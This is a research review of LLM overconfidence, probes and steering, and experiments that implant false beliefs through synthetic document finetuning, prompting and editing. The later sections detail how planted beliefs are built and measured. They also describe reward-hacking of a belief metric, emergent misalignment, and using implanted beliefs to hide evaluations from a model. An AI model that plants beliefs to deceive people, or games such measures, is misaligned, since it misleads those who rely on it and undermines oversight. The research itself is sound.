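When a model states its confidence, it may be imitating how people phrase theirs. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 91.4% of the confidence figures that chat models stated on the life-expectancy questions were multiples of 5%, as people's usually are. In the models where the researchers could compare these figures with the answer probabilities, fewer than 1% of the probabilities were multiples of 5%. If models copy people's habit of rounding, they could easily copy their habit of exaggerating too.

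A closely related explanation is that the model represents its doubts but reports them inaccurately. Cacioli's comparison of stated confidence with token probabilities supports this for one small model. Damani and colleagues' earlier finding that token probabilities ranked answers better than stated confidence did also supports it, and the success of retraining in both recent studies fits it.

A model could produce the same figures by following an action policy of stating high confidence whenever it has decided to go with an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it. The policy doesn't seem to respond to stakes stated in the prompt, since stated confidence, calibration error and Brier scores all stayed about the same when Wang, Zhou and colleagues raised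 the penalty for errors. It could still be a fixed habit from training, but testing that would require changing the training rewards.

Finally, a model may fail to detect its errors. Khaitan and colleagues found that ChatGPT often mistook a plausible first step for most of a proof. In one case it gave a conjecture a 90% chance and then got stuck on inequalities it couldn't prove. Several models in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write* took the style of a text as evidence of its author's age, and those that made the mistake most severely stated 73–88% confidence. A false assumption like this makes a model overconfident wherever the assumption applies, without helping the model.

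Each explanation predicts a different pattern across several measurements. In the table, "other signals" means answer probability, agreement between samples, and the odds at which the model will act.

| Explanation | Stated confidence | Other signals | Where overconfidence pays, at equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated phrasing | Round, stock figures that change with wording or language | Can be accurate | Same gap, unless people write more firmly on those topics |
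| Poor reporting | Too high, and poor at ranking answers | Rank answers better | Same gap |
| Action policy | High once the model commits to an answer | Still carry the doubt, though the model may act boldly | Larger gap in statements and actions, with the same credence |
| Ignorance of errors | Too high on hard questions, often too low on easy ones | Also too high | Same gap |
| False but useful belief | Too high, unless the model under-reports | Also too high | Larger gap on every signal, and correcting it costs something |

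More than one explanation can be true of the same model. Readings of a model's internal activations can supplement the other signals, which have their own faults.

Ignorance is the hardest explanation to tell apart from a useful false belief, because both inflate every measure of the model's confidence. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on each of two sets of questions. If its bets imply a credence of 75% on both sets, the overconfidence looks like ignorance. If they imply 85% on the set where training rewarded firmness and 65% on the other, the reward may have raised the credence. Comparing the model before and after that training would help rule out other differences between the questions as the cause.

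The researchers would still have to show that ChatGPT's optimism about the conjectures helped. In Khaitan and colleagues' study, it worked on every problem on the list, whatever probability it had given, so the study doesn't show that optimism kept it working for longer, which is one way it could conceivably have helped. They could test for a benefit by telling one copy of the model that its real success rate on such problems is about 10%, giving both copies the same working time, and counting how many conjectures each one settles.

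## What internal readings add to stated confidence

Researchers can't always tell from a model's outputs whether it reports its doubts badly or has none. They can also look at its activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it processes a text. In several recent experiments, these activations predicted a model's errors better than its stated confidence did. It is harder to show that activations record what the model believes, because researchers usually train the probes that read them to recognise right answers.

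### How probes and steering work

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. A real layer has thousands of activations for every token, but suppose there are only two, a and b. Researchers run statements that they know to be true or false through the network and record a and b at the last token of each. An algorithm then finds the weights that best separate the true statements from the false ones. Suppose it arrives at the score

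s = a − 0.5b

and converts the score into a probability that the statement is true, using the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

| Statement | Use | a | b | Score | Probability of "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Training | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Paris is in Spain | Training | −1 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Madrid is in Spain | Test | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.78 |
| Madrid is in France | Test | −0.5 | 1.5 | −1.25 | 0.22 |

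The probe classifies both test statements correctly, so it hasn't just memorised the training examples. Harder tests use new subjects, new wordings or a different format, such as a chat instead of plain text. Researchers can also train a second probe on shuffled labels. If that probe does better than chance on new statements, something is wrong with the test.

The weights 1 and −0.5 define a direction in the space of activations. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the network runs. Adding twice this direction to the activations for "Madrid is in France" changes them from (−0.5, 1.5) to (1.5, 0.5), the values for "Madrid is in Spain". The arithmetic guarantees that the probe now classifies the statement as true, so the evidence has to come from what the model outputs next. If it describes people in Madrid voting for the French president, the direction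 affects how the model treats the claim. If its output doesn't change, the probe detected information that the model didn't use for this purpose.

Steering results can mislead too. A large enough push in any direction will disrupt the output, so researchers should compare each steering push with a random push of the same size. They should also check several kinds of output, since a direction that changes a model's stated confidence from 40% to 95% might control only the number it states.

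### Better calibration from inside the model

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a model trained to forecast news events. The model answered questions such as which court would first hear the case against a rapper, usually with some news articles to draw on, and then stated a probability that its answer was right. The researchers trained a probe to predict from the activations in one middle layer whether the answer would prove correct. Their best probe was slightly more elaborate than the one above because it also used how activations varied together over the text.

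On 3,020 answers to 302 new questions, the probe had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for stated confidence. Answers with a stated confidence of about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at about 75% were right 44% of the time. But the probe was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC, a ranking score on which 0.5 is chance, was 0.756, compared with 0.758 for stated confidence.

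The probe's advantage on this test was therefore a better scale. Anyone with the same labelled answers could correct the scale of the model's stated confidence without looking inside the model, for example by reading every stated 75% as 44%. Sarfati and colleagues tried this on mathematics problems but not on the forecasts. For a model trained to state calibrated confidence, the corrected figures had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143. The probe still ranked answers better than any alternative, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865.

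Better ranking by a probe is stronger evidence of information missing from the model's stated confidence, because adjusting the stated figures without changing their order can't improve their ranking. On forecasting questions, a probe on another model, GLM-4.5-Air, scored 0.783 at ranking answers, compared with 0.691 for stated confidence. The advantage remained when the researchers excluded cases where the model had already written a probability in its reasoning. For GLM-4.7-Flash, a similar advantage became too uncertain to rely on when they excluded answers that the model had drafted in its reasoning.

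Sarfati and colleagues conclude that overconfidence is "less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report". If the probe's reading is close to the model's credence, many of the confident errors belong in the cell for low credence and high stated confidence, which covers both bluffs and reporting failures. The dataset's prompts included a statement that a Brier score would decide the reward, so overstating confidence would have lowered it. This is only weak evidence for a reporting failure, because penalties described in a prompt often don't change models' behaviour.

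Other errors look more like ignorance. In one test, a larger version of the forecaster had to answer immediately, without reasoning. When it was wrong, the right answer was usually not among the candidates to which it gave any real probability. Letting it reason corrected only 4% of these errors and produced the same wrong answer 72% of the time. Some of these answers could be false beliefs, but the model might instead have had low credence in every candidate.

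The researchers also checked whether the probe responded to evidence. They removed news articles one at a time and found 460 cases where this moved the stated probability by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these, the model's written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. In those 107 cases, the probe's reading still moved in the same direction as the stated probability 78.5% of the time. A credence should respond to evidence like this, but so would a probe that had picked up the figure the model was about to state.

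### Where the stated figure comes from

If a model has accurate doubts but states high confidence, the two should be separable inside the network. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for them in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One prompt asked the model only to solve a problem, and another only to rate its chance of solving it. They sampled 50 solutions to each problem, then trained one probe to predict the share that were right and another to predict stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe's reading along a single direction correlated at 0.80 with the model's actual success rate.

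The probes for accuracy and stated confidence used almost perpendicular directions. The cosine between them stayed below 0.04 in every layer, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, so accuracy and stated confidence had no special alignment. When the researchers removed ten accuracy-related directions at once, the confidence probe kept at least 96% of its predictive power.

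Miao and Ungar then changed the model's stated confidence by altering its activations. To find the direction in which to shift them, they used 11 prompts, some of which urged the model to be extremely doubtful, and subtracted the average activations at low stated confidence from those at high stated confidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding this direction raised average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45% to 86%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 18%. A direction taken from mathematics problems also shifted stated confidence on trivia. This is good evidence that the direction helps produce the model's stated confidence.

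The researchers used the accuracy probe to choose a target confidence for each problem, then steered the model until it stated roughly that figure. The calibration error fell from 0.351 to 0.033 in Mistral-7B and from 0.360 to 0.107 in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers themselves linked the probe's estimate to the stated confidence, so the improvement doesn't show that the models had access to that estimate. They also never steered the accuracy direction, so we don't know whether the models use it.

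A third prompt required the model to give a confidence rating and then a solution. Here the directions for confidence and accuracy had a negative cosine in some layers, as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but they recorded the activations before the model had written anything, so the written solution can't be the cause, though preparing to solve the problem could be.

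Miao and Ungar think overconfidence is a reporting failure, in which models have the right estimate but fail to state it. *Wired for Overconfidence* supports part of this view by tracing what produces the stated figure. Two models with about 3 billion parameters answered a question and then, in a separate step, rated their confidence from 0 to 99. The researchers took cases where a model was wrong but confident, replaced its answer with the correct one, and repeated the rating step. They measured how this changed the model's preference for high figures over low ones and looked for the components responsible.

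The effect was concentrated in a small part of the network. Keeping the 3,000 most important connections, out of more than half a million, preserved at least 70% of it, and removing them eliminated 74–79% of the preference for high figures on two sets of factual questions. Only about three of the ten most important components for stated confidence were also among the top ten for retrieving the answer. Steering the ten confidence components lowered Llama-3.2-3B's calibration error from 0.570 to 0.020 on one set of trivia questions, and from 0.171 to 0.074 on a multiple-choice test. But Platt scaling, which fits a simple S-shaped curve to the original stated figures, gave a lower error than any of these interventions in all four reported comparisons, so steering was more useful for finding the source of the figures than for correcting them.

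It is less clear that the components reveal a bluff. When asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, one model answered "architect". The researchers replaced this with the correct answer, "politician", a plausible wrong answer, "priest", and an unrelated phrase, "board game". Across many questions, the correct answer lowered the preference for high confidence figures by 8.5 points on average, compared with 7.7 for a plausible wrong answer and 8.7 for an unrelated phrase. The researchers conclude that the model is confident in whatever it has just answered, regardless of the truth. But someone who sincerely believed that Feilden was an architect would also lose confidence if their answer were replaced with "politician" or "priest".

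The researchers also selected cases where inserting the truth sharply lowered confidence. In other cases it raised confidence, and the ten most important components were completely different. The models as a whole therefore sometimes responded to the truth. The researchers measured what the model was inclined to state, not its credence, so the results establish high stated confidence but could reflect either a reporting failure or a real false belief. The small overlap with the components for retrieving answers makes a reporting failure somewhat more likely.

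### What changes when a model plays a role

Role-playing offers a different test, because researchers know which false claims the character would believe. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play ten historical figures and five invented characters from the same periods. For each character, they wrote falsehoods that the character would probably have believed and falsehoods on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have accepted that light waves travel through a substance called the aether.

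They trained a probe on 800 true and 800 false statements that had nothing to do with the roles. They then checked how each role changed its scores. If playing Darwin lowered the score of the aether claim by 0.5 and that of a falsehood Darwin would have rejected by 1.4, the gap would be 0.9. A positive gap means that the role selectively protected the character's beliefs, but both claims could still look false to the probe. The researchers tried several ways of getting Llama 3.3 70B to play the roles:

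- **Prompting.** They described the character in the instructions, and the model identified itself as the character every time. The gap averaged 0.86 and was positive for all 15 characters.
- **In-context examples.** They gave the model up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life without naming the character. With all 32, the model adopted the identity in only about half of its answers, and the gap was 0.46. The smaller gap may partly reflect this weaker adoption of the role.
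- **Ordinary finetuning.** They trained the model on 300 answers in character, and it adopted the identity 98% of the time. The gap was 0.93. But on a scale from the average false statement to the average true one, the character's false beliefs moved up by only 5% of the distance.

In all three cases, the false beliefs still scored close to the falsehoods the character would have rejected. The researchers also tested the model after ordinary finetuning by having it assert a false belief and then telling it that many experts disagreed. It defended the belief only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims the character would have accepted. It often backed down while staying in character, and it used the false belief in later reasoning about 35% of the time.

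These results mostly support placing the model in the cell for low credence and high stated confidence, along with an actor who confidently plays a part. The model wasn't asked for percentages, so its firm assertions have to stand in for stated confidence. The results don't show that it was certain the claims were false. After finetuning, the characters' false beliefs scored 43% of the way from the average falsehood to the average truth, so the probe may have been detecting real uncertainty about plausible old theories.

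More intensive character training had a larger effect. The researchers wrote a short description of each character's outlook, trained the model to prefer answers that fitted that outlook, and then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself. The model then defended the character's false beliefs 62% of the time and reasoned from them 70% of the time. When the researchers retrained the probes on each finetuned model, the gap was 20% of the distance from false to true. Ordinary finetuning produced no gap by this measure, so its earlier effect depended partly on how the researchers took the reading. The intensively trained models also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. These results are better evidence of a change in belief, though the change may be partial.

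Sturgeon and colleagues compared these roles with a model that researchers had finetuned on harmful medical advice. Such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. In this model, statements that denied or praised historical atrocities moved 28% of the way towards the true end of the scale. Across all subjects, the model defended 56% of false claims and reasoned consistently from 82% of them. Its claims about atrocities are the study's best candidates for false beliefs that a model really holds, but the experiment did not test whether holding them is useful.

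### Probes find the experimenter's labels

A serious objection applies to all this evidence. Researchers decide which answers count as right, and an algorithm finds activations that predict those labels. The resulting reading measures correctness, which can differ from what the model believes and from any information it uses.

Suppose a model gives the opening dates of 100 small-town bridges, each with a credence of 0.95, and only 40 are right. A researcher has trained a probe on the model's earlier answers to similar questions. If the activations show that a question is about a small-town bridge, the probe can learn that such answers are right 40% of the time. It will then give each of the 100 answers a probability of 0.4 and be perfectly calibrated. The model had 60 confident false beliefs, but the researcher may wrongly conclude from the probe's output that it doubted its dates and reported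 its doubts badly.

In the forecasting experiment, Eternis-Forecaster was right at least 86% of the time when the news articles mentioned the correct answer and at most about a third of the time when they didn't, so a probe could get much of its accuracy by detecting how helpful the articles looked. Probes that read the activations before the model began to reason already ranked answers with an AUROC of about 0.76. Sarfati and colleagues take this as a sign that the model largely settles its forecast in advance, but the probes may have recognised hard questions instead. Miao and Ungar's accuracy probe also read the activations before the model started its solution, so it too may have detected difficulty rather than the model's confidence.

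A probe trained on true and false statements can fail in a similar way. If the training set includes falsehoods that the model treats as true, the probe is still trained to label them false. It may learn to do so, perhaps by using signs that a statement is obscure or comes from an unreliable kind of text. The probe would then label a claim false even while the model relied on it. Training only on undisputed facts avoids this problem, but the probe might still detect something that merely correlates with truth in those examples.

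Levinstein and Herrmann exposed this fault in earlier probes by testing them on negated sentences. If every training sentence is a plain affirmation, "true" and "true and without a negation" fit the labels equally well, so the probe may learn either one. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track either coherence or how likely a statement is to appear in text, instead of belief.

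Their misaligned model may be an example. It often defended false claims, even on ordinary factual subjects, where the probe's readings had hardly changed. The model may have become more inclined to defend claims it still represented as false, or it may have come to treat them as true in a way the probe missed. The probe's readings can't show which explanation is right, because the probe's reliability is part of the question.

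### What causal tests can answer

The best way to address the worry that a model doesn't use what a probe finds is to change the activations and see how the model responds. Sturgeon and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Li and colleagues, who made models more truthful by shifting activations along a direction associated with truth. Together with Marks and Tegmark's intervention on a supposed truth state, this shows that some directions found with probes affect the model's output, rather than only recording information as tree rings do.

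Steering gives less decisive evidence about belief. Steering a model to be more truthful might change its view of the facts, but it might also make the model more careful or less inclined to repeat popular myths. Checking whether steering also changes the model's answers about what follows from a claim, such as the bridge's age, helps separate these possibilities. The interventions by Miao and Ungar and in *Wired for Overconfidence* can't help separate them, because they control the confidence the model reports.

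Recent probes have also passed tests similar to those earlier probes failed. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe on plain text, and it still separated true from false statements in a chat, with an AUROC of 0.92 for Llama and 0.99 for Qwen 3 8B. A second probe they trained distinguished the falsehoods a character would accept from those it would reject with 95% accuracy. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, so the truth probe was not just detecting what the character would say. Sarfati and colleagues' probe was still better calibrated than stated confidence on two sets of forecasting questions unlike those in training, by 0.064 to 0.089 on sports and 0.140 to 0.178 on other news.

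These tests make it less likely that the probes depend on accidents of wording or subject matter. They don't address the bridge example, where the probe predicts errors very well but the model doesn't doubt its answers. To address it, researchers need to compare the probe with behaviour that doesn't depend on their own labels. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the model was more likely to defend a character's false beliefs against a challenge when those beliefs had higher probe scores. It defended about 7% of the claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above. This is encouraging, but the correlation was only 0.21, and the scores came from a layer of Llama where, by the researchers' own check, the probe did no better than chance in the chat format.

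A more direct test would train a probe on undisputed facts, then apply it to false claims that the model demonstrably relies on in its bets, calculations and plans. Researchers would then steer the model along the probe's direction to see whether it stopped relying on those claims. Finding enough suitable errors in an ordinary model is hard, so researchers have begun to create them by training models on documents that treat a chosen falsehood as true.

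## Experiments that implant false beliefs

Researchers who implant a claim in a model know that the claim is false and when the model learned it. They also have a copy of the model from before this training, so they can compare the two to see what learning the claim changed. With an ordinary error, such as a wrong date for a small-town bridge, they usually have only the model that makes the error.

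### Teaching a model to bake cakes at 450°F

Cake recipes typically call for an oven at 350°F (177°C). Suppose researchers want a model to believe that the standard temperature is 450°F (232°C). In synthetic document finetuning, they train it on thousands of generated documents that treat this claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used the following procedure:

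1. Describe a world in which the claim is true. The description runs to several paragraphs and includes reasons and consequences, for example that high heat makes cakes rise evenly.
2. Have a language model list kinds of documents, such as textbooks and news articles, then plan and write many documents of each kind. A final pass criticises and revises each one.
3. Put the same short tag at the start of every document, and add an equal number of ordinary web pages. The training doesn't score the model on predicting the tag. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tends to bring up the implanted claim in conversations about other things.
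4. Train a finished chat model to predict the next token of all this text, as in pretraining. The main experiments used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.

The documents aren't chats, so a model that later recommends 450°F to a user has transferred the claim from the documents to its own answers.

Models usually began to adopt a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. When the researchers wrote the same total of 40,000 documents from a wider range of prompts, the models used the claim much more in related tasks, though their answers to direct questions hardly changed. Attributing the claim to well-known people and institutions made no clear difference.

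### Twenty-four falsehoods and three methods

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims fell into four classes.

| Class | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing the model has read |
| Before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of a particular event |
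| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science |

The researchers compared synthetic document finetuning with prompting and mechanistic editing. For prompting, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive versions of the instructions that precede a conversation, and the researchers kept the most effective one. For mechanistic editing, they used AlphaEdit, which directly changes the weights that link a subject to a fact about it. AlphaEdit works on single sentences, such as one that gives the best temperature for baking cakes, so they had to break each description into sentences like this.

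The researchers then measured belief depth, or how closely an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge. They tested whether the model used the claim in related tasks, whether it maintained the claim when challenged, and whether its activations represented the claim as true.

The related tasks tested belief in the claim indirectly. For the cake claim, the model might have to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, or estimate what bakeries spend on oven maintenance. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth. The researchers discarded unclear responses, so their belief rate is the share of clear responses that fitted the false claim. If 60 of 100 responses fitted the false claim, 20 fitted the truth and 20 were unclear, the rate would be 75%.

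Prompted and finetuned models both used the implanted claims widely, though less so when the claims were egregious. Edited models mostly did not use them. One false claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. The researchers asked the models whether a finance degree should add psychology courses or keep to quantitative methods. The prompted and finetuned models recommended psychology and cited the same invented research. The edited model discussed both options without mentioning the research.

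AlphaEdit, a model-editing method, can make a model link cake baking to a new temperature, but it is badly suited to implanting a story with causes and effects. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models on queries where the new answer should be right and queries where it should be wrong, and concluded that most of the apparent gains from such methods came from shortcuts.

### Why some claims survive a challenge

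The researchers challenged the prompted and finetuned models on the false claim in three tests. In the first, they told the model that its recent training had taught it something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. In the second, they asked it to find the errors in a text based on the claim. In the third, Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns arguing against the claim and pointing out contradictions. Prompted models often abandoned the claim, but finetuned models mostly kept it, except for some egregious claims. The finetuned models often argued back with details from the description of the false world.

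This is probably because a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model still associates cakes with 350°F, and the only support for 450°F is a passage earlier in the conversation. An instruction to rely on first principles pushes the model away from that passage and back toward its older knowledge. Finetuning changes the weights, so the model itself favours 450°F and can give reasons for it. The challenger then has to argue against what the model has learned.

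Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and told it to check for contradictions with other facts. Allowing it up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning did not consistently weaken the claims. In one case, the model noted that 350°F is common advice and still settled on 450°F. The model switched sides in at most 10% of its reasoning. The researchers note that current training may not teach models to question what they believe, and that future training could.

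Implanted claims that contradict basic knowledge are brittle because they conflict with so much else the model has learned. Under an inverse cube law of gravity, doubling the distance between two bodies would cut the force between them to an eighth instead of a quarter, and most of what the model has learned about orbits would be wrong. The finetuning documents revise little of that knowledge to fit the false law. The finetuned model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as an error when asked to criticise a text. Whether it believed the law seems to have depended on which part of its knowledge it used for the task.

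Slocum and colleagues could partly predict this brittleness from how much probability the model gave, before the training, to the false option in multiple-choice questions about each claim. That probability accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between claims on most of their measures. A wrong opening date for a little-known bridge would presumably be among the easier falsehoods to implant.

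### What probes still detect

The researchers trained a truth probe on 200 ordinary true and false statements and applied it to the implanted claims. In both the prompted and the finetuned models, the probe usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most egregious claims. Models often abandon prompted claims when challenged, so passing this test isn't enough to show a lasting belief.

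In a stricter test, the probe could use any trace that might reveal the falsehoods. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which they implanted nothing. They trained a probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. The probe identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

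A probe can succeed without detecting disbelief. The generated documents used words for surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe responded to this difference. But the probe also used features connected with hypothetical scenarios, as we might expect if the model stored some of the claims as suppositions.

### One model for any falsehood

Synthetic document finetuning needs a new training run for every set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model to believe any claim placed in a marked part of its prompt. Each training document followed a prompt containing the claim it supported. They included some true claims so that the model would not learn to associate the marker with falsehood. They also included ordinary questions with the marked part empty or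 irrelevant. They then tested the model, mainly Qwen3-8B, on claims it had not seen in training.

The researchers wanted the model to treat a claim in its prompt as something it already knew, so they counted a response as belief only if it acted on the claim and never mentioned the prompt as the source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 claims, and 0.86 after training on 10,000. Beyond the first 100 claims, each tenfold increase added about 0.1. In one example, the prompt included the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. When a user asked how old the company was, the model wrote in its reasoning that it remembered this founding date, and it answered 28, taking the current year to be 2023.

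The belief rate measures how often a model goes along with a claim without mentioning where the claim came from. In a smaller experiment, the original model already went along with 30% of the claims, but it usually cited the prompt, so its belief rate was only 8%. After training, a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, went along with about 90% of the claims, but at most 20% of its responses did so without citing the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger conclude that it was mostly just following the marked text. Citing the prompt suggests that a model is accepting a claim for the sake of the conversation, but a model that doesn't cite it may be doing the same, having learned to leave out the source.

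The trained model also gave up the claims more easily than models finetuned separately on each claim. A simulated user asked the model about a claim, asked whether it was sure, and then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. Across 80 claims, the original model kept the claim in 0.6% of conversations and the trained model in 47%. In a comparison on 25 claims, the separately finetuned models kept the claim more often than the trained model did.

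The researchers then used reinforcement learning to stop the model from citing its prompt, rewarding it only when it acted on the claim and never named the source. This raised the share of claims it maintained when challenged from 47% to 55%, and on some tests brought its belief rate level with that of separate finetuning. But Sutradhar and Roger warn that they had trained the model to score well on their measure of belief. It could have earned the reward by learning not to mention the prompt, without believing the claim any more strongly.

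Some of the failed attempts show how misleading the measure can be. In one run with a higher learning rate, the belief rate reached 1.0 as the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing, and a model that writes no reasoning can't mention its prompt there.

### The Jacobian lens

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief inside the network using the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which tokens the activations in an earlier layer make the model more likely to output.

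The method uses a matrix, fitted on sample texts, that approximates how small changes in middle-layer activations affect those in the last layer. If raising one middle-layer activation by 0.1 typically raises a particular final activation by 0.3, the matrix entry for that pair is 3. Multiplying the middle-layer activations by the matrix gives an estimate of the final ones. The researchers converted this estimate into token scores in the usual way, then counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken", in English or Chinese.

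The table gives the average count in the middle layers just after each model read a claim in the marked part of the prompt.

| Model | Claim | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Finetuned on one false claim | That claim | 0.006 |
| Finetuned on one false claim | False claims it was not finetuned on | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe its prompt | False | 0.013 |
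| Trained to believe its prompt | True | 0.010 |

The model trained to believe its prompt therefore showed almost no sign of registering a false claim as false. Fitting a new lens to each trained model gave the same result, so the low count wasn't simply due to using a lens made for the original model.

However, the training had weakened this signal more generally. When the researchers put other false statements in the prompt without the marker, the falsity count was 1.74 for the original model and between 0.31 and 0.34 for the trained ones. The count also didn't predict which claims the model would keep under push-back (the correlation was 0.03), though after reinforcement learning, claims with a higher count were somewhat less likely to survive. A low count also shows only an absence of visible disbelief, which could occur if the model were absorbed in a role.

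### Believing or playing a believer

A model that role-plays a belief well enough will pass any test of its outputs, so the tests above could all be measuring role-play. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that language models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to role-play, which makes it hard to tell whether researchers have changed a model's beliefs or only led it to play a role.

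Slocum and colleagues show that a model can do well on the simpler tests by pretending to believe a claim. They told an unmodified model that a claim was false and asked it to pretend the claim was true, and it scored well on open and multiple-choice questions. Its score fell when they told it to scrutinise its reasoning, whereas finetuned models mostly kept affirming the implanted claims. The researchers take this as evidence that the finetuned models aren't just pretending.

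The evidence is weaker than it looks, because finetuning might have produced a performance that doesn't end when the model is told to answer according to what it actually believes. A cooperative actor would take that instruction as a request to stop pretending and would obey it. But Sturgeon and colleagues' results with their most intensively trained historical characters suggest that training can make a role hard to set aside.

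In another, more informative experiment, Slocum and colleagues labelled every training document as synthetic text meant to make models believe something false. The labels reduced belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others, even though the model could easily recognise the labelled documents as false when asked. The researchers then trained a model on chats in which it was instructed to pretend that the claim was true. It stopped asserting the claim once they removed those instructions. Training on documents therefore had a different result from training a model to pretend, as we would expect if the documents did more than teach a role. But the chats may have taught a role tied to the instructions, while the documents taught one that didn't depend on instructions.

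One proposed test of whether a model believes an implanted claim is to choose a claim that would be dangerous to act on. Suppose researchers train a model to say that a poisonous mushroom is safe, and a user tells it he is about to cook one. If the model was only role-playing, it might warn him. But some models give harmful advice while role-playing, so a model that doesn't warn him may still not believe the claim. Safety training could also make a model cautious about wild mushrooms in general, so it might warn him even if it believed this one was safe.

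A stricter remedy would be to implant 100 false claims among true ones, train the model to identify 50 of the falsehoods, and test whether it can identify the other 50. If the model still represented the claims as false, this training should teach it to use that information. But the model could also succeed by detecting traces of how the researchers wrote the documents, such as too many words expressing surprise. Slocum and colleagues' stricter probe, which applies a similar idea to activations, has the same weakness. Failure to identify the other 50 would be more informative, but it would show only that this training had not brought out any hidden knowledge.

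Whether the model holds a belief or only plays a role matters most if it would behave differently in an untested situation, perhaps one with much higher stakes. If the supposed role works like a belief in every setting, there is little left to dispute.

### How sure are the models?

None of these experiments measures how confident a model is in the implanted claim. A belief rate of 0.86 is a share of responses, so it could come from a model with high confidence in most claims and low confidence in the rest, or from one with fairly high confidence in all of them. No published study appears to measure calibration on implanted claims, though two studies measure something close to confidence.

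*CaseEdit* (2025) measured answer probabilities after edits with AlphaEdit. A single edit moved most of the probability to the new answer but often left some on the original, correct one. The probability of the new answer gradually fell as the researchers added further edits on unrelated subjects, up to 200 in total.

The blog post *what happens when you train models on false facts* used a truth probe to estimate the probabilities of statements before and after synthetic document finetuning. In Llama-3 8B, the probability of a false claim about baking cakes with frozen butter rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but the probabilities of statements that this claim should have made more likely barely changed. The probability that the results of mathematical expressions depend on where you are rose from 0.40 to 0.94. These numbers are hard to read as credences, because the model surely wasn't 40% confident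 before finetuning that arithmetic varies from place to place.

The same post found that finetuning on falsehoods reduced the average difference between the probabilities of unrelated true and false statements from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on mathematics problems also reduced it, to 0.75, so the falsehoods may not have been the only cause.

A calibration study would need to implant true claims as well as false ones. Suppose researchers implanted 50 obscure truths and 50 obscure falsehoods with equally convincing documents, and the model stated 90% confidence in all of them. Its calibration error would be 0.4, but its confidence would be reasonable given what it had read. Comparing the stated confidence with the bets the model accepts would be more revealing.

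### Who benefits

The more plausible claims implanted by synthetic document finetuning are the best candidates so far for false beliefs in language models. The researchers know the claims are false, and the model uses them in its reasoning on tasks where nobody rewards it for repeating them. But there is no sign that the claims help the model, and correcting its baking temperature from 450°F to 350°F would improve its baking advice.

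Implanting a falsehood can also make a model more likely to accept other falsehoods. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite. The original model assigned an average probability of 0.008 to the invented things being real, compared with 0.343 for models finetuned on a single false claim.

Implanted false beliefs are meant to benefit the researchers, who might want to replace a model's knowledge of something dangerous with a plausible falsehood, or to see how the model behaves when it doesn't know it is being tested. For the second purpose, it might not be enough for the model to accept the false claim without believing it. If it was only pretending that the test scenario was real, it could behave well because it knew it was being tested.

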